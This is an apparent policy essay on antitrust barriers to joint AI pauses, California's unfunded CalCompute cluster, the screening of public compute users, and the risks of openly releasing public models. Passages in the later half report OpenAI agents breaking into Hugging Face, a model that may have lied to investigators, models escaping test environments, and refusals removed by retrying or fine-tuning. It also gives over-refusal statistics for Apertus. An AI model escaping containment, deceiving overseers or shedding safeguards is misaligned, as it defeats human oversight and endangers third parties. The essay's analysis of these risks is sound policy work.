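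Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically treat some kinds as illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

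The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. If each laboratory decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with an auditor who can trigger pauses, the pause is easier to defend, but one company's failed test can still hold up another company's product. A direct agreement between laboratories is the riskiest. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

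Safety may not be a defense against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court might be more sympathetic to an AI company, because AI's dangers fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

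European law creates similar problems. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI developers and concluded that several could violate Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

Sharing safety findings carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down, because a developer that learns about a flaw from a rival can still release whatever it likes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Just Security, but SpaceX's AI business and all startups are outside it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

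On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails. They instead cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's reply two days later that his company would not wait for one, and OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks.

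The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Working together on safety does not prove that the companies agreed to limit their products, so the case may depend largely on what they discussed.

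### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already proposed an exemption in July, in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would cover risks such as help with biological weapons, theft by hostile states, loss of human control and AI that improves itself dangerously. The office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) presents the bill as a narrow way to share information about threats and coordinate defenses, but it would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training and release of models.

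Before such a delay, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, but they would not need approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase overall risk.

The burden of proof is a serious safeguard, because a joint slowdown can also be profitable. A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute would save $1 billion by cutting 10 percent, without fearing that its rivals would overtake it. The bill's weakest part is its secrecy, because the government could not publish the notices, and customers and smaller competitors might never learn of an agreement that affected them. The bill also sets no limit on how long a delay may last.

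Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad one, which the Trump administration has dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that seek both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Antimonopoly writers are also critical of the request, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

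Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Guidance would be easier to change than a statute, but Just Security notes that the agencies often take months to answer a company's request.

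Felstead's preferred solution is a law that makes developers stop when their models reach specified danger levels. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The law would also be the best answer to the problem described by the race model, because no developer could gain by ignoring the limit, however many competitors there were. But Congress has not passed such a law, and a US law would not bind Chinese developers.

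### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in AI companies could measure whether competition reduces caution. They could record a developer's testing plan each week and check whether it changes when a rival unexpectedly releases a better model. Suppose a developer planned 30 days of safety tests and cut them to 18 after the rival's release. If this happened repeatedly, and the developer dropped tests instead of finding faster ways to run them, competition would be the likely cause. If plans rarely changed after such releases, the race model would describe the industry poorly.

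The evaluators should also record each developer's lead over its rivals. If developers cut their tests mainly when a rival was close behind, equal access to chips could be dangerous even if the number of companies stayed the same. If the number of rivals mattered more, separation would be fairly safe and large compute subsidies would need more care. Researchers could also try the same attacks on different companies' models to find out how many flaws the models share. Having several developers protects society more when their models have fewer flaws in common.

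## What public compute programs have built, and what could be trained on them

Outside evaluators can't be fully independent of AI companies while they rely on those companies for computing power. Public compute programs could give them their own machines, but someone could use the same machines to train a dangerous model. California has come closest to designing a public cloud with safety testing in mind, but it hasn't funded one yet.

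### CalCompute, a public cloud without a budget

CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, began as part of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models assess them for severe dangers, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. It also contained know-your-customer checks, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). If a customer used enough compute to train one of these models, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to verify the customer's identity, ask about the purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to stop the work.

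Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a community group that campaigns for the project. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which kept CalCompute and dropped the customer checks.

AI safety groups, labor organizations and Anthropic all supported SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The document describes CalCompute as a cluster for AI research and safety testing. Safety advocates and supporters of public compute agreed on the bill, at least while the cluster had not been built.

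The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, with a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", within the University of California if possible, and staff to run it and help people use it. A program that mainly handed out vouchers for private clouds would not qualify. The law assigns the planning to a consortium of 14 unpaid members: four from universities and national laboratories, three from labor organizations, three from public-interest groups and four technical experts. Their report to the legislature, due January 1, 2027, must cover costs, funding, governance and a process for choosing users and projects. CalCompute is meant to advance safe AI, but the law sets no size for the cluster and no rule for refusing dangerous projects.

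None of this takes effect until the legislature provides money. In April 2026, Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) listed one request for carrying out SB 53, which would fund a manager and $360,000 worth of temporary staff and consultants at the Department of Technology. The agenda did not mention CalCompute. The state's May budget revision then left the project out, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). California was losing billions of dollars in federal funding, but its revenue forecast had risen by $16.8 billion over three years, the California Budget & Policy Center reported. A $400 million cluster would have used about 2.4 percent of that increase.

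The UC CalCompute Coalition points out that the official consortium can't form without an appropriation. So an independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency set up its own consortium, with the agency's approval. Its members include researchers from seven California universities. The group expects to report by January 1 on which institutions have computing power, who still needs it and how they could share it.

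This doesn't seem to count as the report that SB 53 describes, because the officials named in the law haven't appointed anyone to write it. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an official listing, shows the deadline but no filing. The most useful parts for legislators would be the price of the cluster and the rules for choosing its users, but the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research* lists its work on both as in progress.

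### Paying for independent tests

On November 16, 2026, the Government Operations Agency proposed that CalCompute be a publicly owned and operated cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced models, check companies' safety measures and look for security risks. Daniel Romo, who directs the self-organized consortium, supports the idea but told StateScoop it was "such a small aspect" of the project. He mainly wants to give universities, nonprofits and communities more say over AI.

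The proposal is part of a larger plan by Newsom, who also wants the state to set baseline safety standards, require independent testing at every stage of development and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The agency would pay for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations. The state has until January 2028 to certify those organizations under another new law, SB 813, so the surcharge may raise little before then. If ten developers eventually paid $5 million a year each and the state added 10 percent, the surcharge would raise $5 million a year, enough for 100 chips at an installed cost of $50,000 each. That many chips would be useful for a laboratory but would make a very small cloud computing service. The surcharge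 would also give developers a reason to buy less testing, unless the state set a minimum.

METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face gives an idea of what independent work costs. METR used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records of about 1,200 agents, including more than 70,000 messages between them. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. That is more than the $360,000 that California's technology department wanted for temporary help with SB 53.

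A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because AI did so much of the reading.

A public cluster could have helped with this. At $4 an hour per chip, $400,000 would rent about 700 H100s for six days. Investigators could have used them to run another developer's open-weight model on the same messages, then read the passages on which the two models disagreed themselves. OpenAI would then not have supplied both the funding and the only model used to read the messages.

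But owning chips would not have given METR the messages, which belonged to OpenAI, and METR would probably still have to pay for credits to question a closed model. The hypothetical $5 million surcharge could pay for about 12 inquiries the size of METR's each year, which may be a better use of the money than 100 chips when the models are closed.

SB 53 would let the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute. If AI developers became large donors, their donations would create the same conflict of interest as METR's free credits. The EU hasn't solved this problem either. In June it set up a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, but TNW notes that this did not settle who pays for the computing.

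### How the programs compare

Other governments have gone further than California. In the table, the figure for the National AI Research Resource is an estimate of its actual size. The other figures are the number of H100s each budget could buy at $50,000 apiece if it were spent on nothing else.

| Program | Budget | H100s | Users | Owner or host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Mainly company donations | About 5,000 | Researchers | Companies and public institutions |
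| Empire AI (New York) | $400 million | At most 8,000 | More than 250 researchers | University consortium |
| EuroHPC, including its AI factories (EU) | €7 billion for 2021–2027 | At most 160,000 | Researchers, free of charge | Public bodies |
| AI Research Resource (Britain) | £300 million | At most 8,000 | UK-based researchers | Public bodies |
| California Community Colleges' plan | $21 million requested | At most 420 | The colleges | The colleges |
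| CalCompute | None yet | None yet | Undecided | University of California, if possible |

The federal, European and British figures come from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which has an interest in showing that existing programs are too small. Empire AI's budget comes from a commentary in CalMatters (2025) that recommends CalCompute as a model for the federal government.

EuroHPC, the European supercomputing program, has a budget of about $8 billion, which covers seven years and includes ordinary scientific supercomputers as well as AI. Anthropic spent more than that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The EU planned 15 AI factories by 2026. If they shared the whole EuroHPC budget equally, each would get about €470 million, somewhat more than Empire AI.

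Empire AI opened its first system, Alpha, in 2024 with money from the Simons Foundation, and then added a second, Beta. It expected to finish a permanent center at the University at Buffalo in 2026. It has ten member institutions and counted more than 85 projects when it announced Beta. If 85 projects shared 5,000 chips equally, each would have about 59.

Safety research appears to be a small part of Empire AI's work. *Empire AI Newsletter, June 2026* (Keshav 2026) describes four recent projects, one of which aims to make language models safer and more transparent. The others concern proteins and batteries. Four projects are too few to estimate safety's share of the total. New York is also funding safety research separately. A new center at Binghamton University will study AI safety and security, funded by a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state university system. New York's approach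 is probably a better model for California than providing chips alone, because safety research also needs people to design the tests and interpret the results.

California's colleges mostly want cheaper and more private chatbots. *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that the community college system has asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California is considering something similar, although it announced another ChatGPT deal with OpenAI in November. Under its previous contract, it paid at least $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would buy a year of ChatGPT for 175,000 people, so the colleges' network would save money only if it served more people than that. A network of this size could run existing models but would need about 19 years to perform 10^26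 operations.

### Training a leading model on 5,000 chips

A cluster as large as the federal pilot could in principle train a model at the threshold that SB 53 uses to define frontier models. If the cluster keeps 5,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the time needed is:

10^26 / (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 580 days

The UC CalCompute Coalition puts the pilot's total speed at 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, somewhat less than the peak speed of 5,000 H100s. At that speed, the run would take about 770 days.

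No public program is likely to give all its machines to one user for a year and a half. But the training time falls quickly if developers keep finding more efficient methods. The next table shows how long it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today if efficiency improves sixfold a year, one of the estimates discussed earlier.

| Years from now | All 5,000 chips | A project with 250 chips |
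|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 days | 32 years |
| 1 | 96 days | 5 years |
| 2 | 16 days | 11 months |
| 3 | 3 days | 8 weeks |

A project starting three years from now with a twentieth of the cluster could match today's model in about two months. With threefold gains, a project starting two years from now would still need 64 days on all 5,000 chips, so the forecast depends heavily on the rate of gains.

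These times assume that public researchers learn new methods as soon as companies do. Companies keep many of their methods secret and have data and practice environments that a university would struggle to copy. But many leading models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, need fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the 5,000 chips could already finish a run of 10^25 operations in 58 days. A lack of know-how may now do more than the shortage of chips to prevent a dangerous training run on a public cluster.

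Public compute could also create developers that are exempt from the strictest rules. SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup that used free public machines to train a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. California could fix this by making a safety framework a condition of any large grant of compute.

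### Why existing models need far fewer chips

Most people who want a capable model can download an open-weight one and run or fine-tune it instead of training their own.

Engineers estimate the operations for a language model with two rules of thumb:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

running operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training. To process one token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about three times as much computation per token because the computer also calculates how to change each parameter.

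Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a small group with 32 H100s, again working at 40 percent of their peak speed:

| Job | Tokens | Operations | Time on 32 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 30 years |
| Improve it with reinforcement learning | 10 billion | 8 × 10^21 | 7 days |
| Fine-tune it on a set of documents | 100 million | 6 × 10^19 | 78 minutes |
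| Have it write text | 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | 26 minutes |

The reinforcement learning figure covers both generating a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each and training on them. Generating text is less computationally efficient than training, so the jobs that involve generating text could take several times longer, but they would still need only a tiny fraction of the original computing.

A public program therefore can't prevent misuse of existing models by limiting each user to a few chips. Turning away a suspicious user would also achieve little, because they could rent 32 H100s from a commercial cloud and do the fine-tuning for about $170. For jobs this cheap, the marginal risk of free public chips, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could do without them, is very small.

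Free chips make more difference for jobs that cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A run of 10^23 operations, the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked executive order, costs about $280,000 at commercial prices. Few graduate students could pay that, but a project with 250 public H100s could finish the run in 12 days at no cost to the student. If such a model could help design a more contagious virus, the public program would have removed a real financial obstacle to training it.

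### Screening users and projects

The existing programs check who their users are mainly by limiting who can apply. Empire AI serves researchers at its member institutions, and Britain's program serves researchers based in the UK. A university knows its staff better than a commercial cloud provider knows a customer with a credit card, and it can discipline them. But a trusted professor can still propose a dangerous project, and an outsider can get in with a stolen password.

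The customer checks in SB 1047 would not have closed these gaps, because they covered only clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. A public cluster of 5,000 would have been far too small to qualify. The new US export rule on remote access could require a European center to find out whether Chinese companies were using more than about 750 H100s' worth of its computing, but it doesn't require the center to find out what anyone is training.

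A limit on project size would miss the most worrying biological work. A grant of 250 H100s for 30 days allows about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, more than twice the threshold Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Usage records don't show what data a model is trained on, so someone has to ask, and a panel that chooses projects for their scientific merit might not do so.

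Public programs could screen projects for dangerous uses better than commercial clouds can, because they can require users to let them inspect code and data in exchange for free access. A program could ask every applicant whether their project involves biological data or cyberattack tools, and send the risky proposals to outside experts. Even if experts spent ten hours on each of Empire AI's 85 projects, the reviews would take one person about half a year.

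The program also needs to check that people do what they proposed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's research on shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems to AI. Ostrom found that those that lasted tended to have clear rules about who belonged, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that grew with the seriousness of the offense. On a public cluster, a researcher who ran a harmless job outside the approved plan might get a warning, while one who secretly trained a model on dangerous virus data should lose access at once.

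Researchers may object to such monitoring because it could let officials read their unpublished work, and a government could use safety reviews to block research that embarrasses it. Review by a university committee that includes outside biologists and allows appeals would be less open to political pressure than review by the governor's office.

### Keeping dangerous models contained

A cluster for testing frontier models would need stronger security than one for ordinary research. Newsom's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If OpenAI could not contain its agents during a cybersecurity test, a university should not assume it can contain similar agents on machines shared with hundreds of researchers.

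California could keep a separate set of machines for these tests, with no live internet access and a switch that stops every job. That would reduce the benefit of sharing, because the machines would sit idle between tests. This might be acceptable with the 100 chips from the imagined surcharge, but it would be much more wasteful with 5,000.

Theft is another danger. Researchers need a closed model's weights to study how it works inside. If five developers each put a copy of their best model on CalCompute, a thief who broke in could take all five, so developers would have good reason to refuse. For the most capable models, it would be safer for evaluators to work on the developer's own machines under rules that prevent the developer from interfering. The evaluators could use the public cluster to analyze the results and to study open-weight models.

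### How to find out whether the benefits outweigh the risks

The amount of safety research on a public cluster would not prove that the cluster helped, because researchers might have done the same work elsewhere. Applicants who just miss getting a grant offer a better test. They resemble those who just succeed, so what they do next suggests what would have happened without public compute. A program could follow them for a year. These numbers are invented:

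| Projects that narrowly missed a grant | Number | Went ahead on other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of AI models | 40 | 10 |
| Training on virus data | 40 | 32 |

In this example, public compute would add about 30 safety tests but only 8 biological projects that would not otherwise happen. Cheap commercial computing would already have spread most of the risk. If the numbers were reversed, the program would mostly be paying for dangerous work that its users could not otherwise afford, and it should stop accepting such projects or tighten its reviews.

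The counts alone would not be enough, because one model that helps someone start a pandemic could outweigh hundreds of safety tests. Independent biologists should judge how dangerous the 8 projects were and whether the program's screening would have caught them. Evaluators should also record how often the extra safety tests found a serious flaw that the developer had missed, and whether the developer fixed it. If developers ignored the findings, more chips would do little for safety until a regulator could make the developers respond.

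## Do openly released public models spread dangerous capabilities?

Adapting an existing model takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train one from scratch. The models a public program publishes could therefore matter more for misuse than the machines it lends out. Many advocates of public AI want those models to be fully open, but the ones governments have helped pay for so far are much weaker than the models companies already give away.

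### What public money has built

Switzerland has gone furthest. On July 24, the Swiss national supercomputing center (CSCS) and two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, announced Apertus 1.5, which comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (CSCS, 2026). CSCS contributed more than 10 million processor-hours to Apertus and related models, and the board that oversees the two universities also helped pay, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. At $4 an hour, that computing alone would have cost over $40 million.

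Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* reports that the larger version was trained on 17 trillion tokens. By rule of thumb, that took about 7 × 10^24 operations, a little below the threshold of 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training on another 7 trillion tokens would exceed that threshold.

| Model | Main funders | Parameters | What the developers released |
|---|---|---|---|
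| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public institutions | 8 and 70 billion | Weights, data, code, training recipes and intermediate versions |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit | 7 and 32 billion | Much the same as Apertus |
| EuroLLM | European research grants and public supercomputers | Up to 22 billion | Weights, web and instruction data, and code |
| OpenEuroLLM | EU and national programs | Small reference models so far | Those models; the project plans fully open ones |

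The Allen Institute's OLMo is only partly public. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million to the institute's open models for scientists, and Nvidia committed $77 million. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million processor-hours on four public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues favor public AI but call the quality of its models "unremarkable" compared with the leading open-weight families.

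Those leading families come from companies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

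Apertus trails by much more. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version scored 70.1 percent on a test of how well models call outside software tools, against 71.6 percent for Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size from December 2024. Since Llama 3.3 was behind the frontier when it came out, Apertus is probably at least two years behind the best closed models on such tasks. Its makers say they aren't trying to compete with frontier models. Still, people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026).

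### Why nobody can take a model back

Once people have copied a model's weights to their own machines, the developer can no longer monitor its use, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Some safeguards remain when a model's weights are released, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and a modest amount of training can undo the refusals. Often users can get past the refusals without any retraining. When AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but AISI got around the refusals by trying again a few times.

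The Apertus team assumes that users can remove its refusals. Xu and colleagues write that the main defense against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability. People who download it must leave an email address and accept a usage policy, but the license lets them pass copies on, so this records little more than who downloaded it directly.

Refusal training also makes a model less useful to honest users. On a set of requests meant to be harmless but sound dangerous, the smaller Apertus refused 3.6 percent before the final stages of training and 81.5 percent after them. Some of those requests do deserve a refusal, so the true error rate is lower. These mistaken refusals affect a hospital that uses the model as published, while a criminal can remove the refusal training. More refusal training is therefore a poor substitute for deciding carefully whether to publish a model openly.

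### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to make that decision in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor estimates a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing tools already allow, in six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defenses already in place.
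4. Gather evidence of how much the open model adds.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had skipped steps. For instance, a study might show that a model gives dangerous biological information without checking whether a search engine gives it too. In their own worked examples, they judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws automatically, at least with the models of the time, and considerable for making fake intimate images of real people.

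Apertus passes this test easily for weapons. On a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking, the larger version got 56.7 percent right and Llama 3.3 got 57.1 percent. Anyone can already download Llama 3.3 and far stronger models, so someone who wanted help with a weapon would have no reason to choose Apertus.

A public model adds the most risk where it outperforms all other models, and public developers often build models for neglected fields. Apertus, for example, is unusually good at Romansh, a Swiss minority language. Bilingual judges gave its smaller version 77 out of 100 for translating German into one Romansh variety, against 3.5 for EuroLLM and zero for a model from Mistral. A scammer targeting Romansh speakers would gain something from Apertus. That is a small danger, but a public laboratory that built the first good open model of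 virus genomes would create a much larger one, even if the model couldn't hold a conversation.

A general public model at the frontier would also be different, because publishing it would give attackers its abilities months before they could get them elsewhere. The damage depends on what defenders would have done with those months. Suppose defenders with access to the closed model fix the weaknesses it can find at a steady rate and finish in a year, while attackers with an open copy do damage in proportion to the share still unfixed. One unit in the table is the damage attackers would do in a month if nothing had been fixed. Publishing at once would then cause 6 units of damage in total.

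| Months until another open model catches up | Damage if the public model stays closed | Damage added by publishing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 6.0 |

With a three-month lag like Raschka's, more than half of the damage would happen even if the model stayed closed. With a six-month lag, publishing immediately would cause three-quarters of it. The lag for hacking is closer to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tests. The calculation also assumes that defenders use the extra time. If hospitals and small companies fix nothing until an attack is under way, keeping the model closed mostly postpones the damage.

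The marginal-risk test has a flaw for public bodies and companies alike, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn publish a model 5 percent more dangerous than the previous one, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the tenth model is 63 percent more dangerous than the original baseline. So the test needs an upper limit that doesn't move with each release.

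### What the misuse studies found

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find the worst that an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking competitions and, with web browsing, at hazardous biology. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The release may have slightly raised the biological capabilities available from open models.

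This is the right kind of test, since it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer, and the result reflects only the training methods of 2025, while copies of gpt-oss will still be around when better methods exist. The Apertus team used a less intensive version. It removed the refusals from each release candidate, checked by hand whether the model would help with weapons and other serious crimes, and let outside evaluators do the same. A bad result could block the release. Removing refusals reveals the capabilities a model already has, but not how much an attacker could add through further training.

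**Filtering the training data.** A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data that left out text related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood.

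That is impressive, but training on 300 million tokens takes little computing. By the same rule of thumb as before, one H100 could train a model of this size on that many tokens in less than nine hours, for about $35. The harder part for an attacker would be collecting the text and knowing which of it to trust. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that was given to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know where to find such information.

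Hacking skills are harder to filter out. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and no developer wants to remove those. Knowledge of particular pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of biology.

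The best evidence on whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory is partly reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

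Those percentages come from about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025. The best open models are now well ahead of those, so its results are weak evidence of what a novice could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

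The evidence on hacking is more worrying. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open models were about 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It tested them on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, unlike many real ones. In another study that Epoch AI lists, GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on unpatched versions, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

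None of these models came from a public program. If a government published a model as good as GLM-5.3 today, it would add little to this danger, because GLM-5.3 is already available. Publishing one as good as the best closed models would add a good deal, and existing evidence suggests that filtering the training data couldn't fix this.

### What open models do for safety research and defense

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, including part of AISI's work. Companies' open-weight models are enough for much of this research. Developers of fully open models also publish the training data and earlier versions of the model, which researchers can use to find out when during training an unsafe habit appears, and perhaps which data caused it. People studying Apertus have built a detector that uses the model's internal activity to identify false statements, and another that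 detects when the model is about to start repeating itself.

Even a public model two years behind the frontier is capable enough for studying many questions about how training shapes behavior. Researchers can't use Kimi to study those questions because its training data is secret. To study dangers that appear only in very capable models, such as agents that break out of a test, researchers need access to frontier models, but not necessarily their own copies.

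Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, the platform Nvidia has agreed to buy, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that claim overstated because a criminal gang can change tactics within a week, while a hospital can't.

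Both sides have a point, and open weights probably help some defenders more than others. A technology company with its own security engineers can use a new model immediately, and open weights let it examine confidential logs on its own machines without the risk of a supplier cutting it off. Most hospitals would need someone to run the model for them, which doesn't require open weights.

### Release policies for a public developer

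A public body that trains a model has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

| Policy | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps specialized knowledge, especially in biology, out of every copy | Does little against hacking; outside sources can fill the gaps |
| Staged access | Gives defenders and testers time before the weights come out | Useless if the stage is too short |
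| Hosted use without weights | Keeps monitoring, bans and withdrawal possible | Users depend on the host and must trust it with their data |
| Capability ceiling | Stops a dangerous release before it happens | Depends on tests that may miss something |

Filtering takes few resources, but a developer has to do it before training. The Apertus team built version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, so a filter applied now would not remove what the model has already learned. Filtering also limits openness, because a developer that publishes its data should leave out the documents it removed. Releasing them would give people a ready-made collection of dangerous text.

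Moonshot used a form of staged access for Kimi K3.1 Pro, offering the model on its own servers on October 23 and promising the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days is enough time to find embarrassing bugs but hardly enough to repair the world's software. A public developer could instead withhold a model's weights until another open model matched its capabilities. Under that rule, Apertus could come out immediately, while a frontier model would wait for months. In the earlier calculation, a six-month wait avoids three-quarters of the damage.

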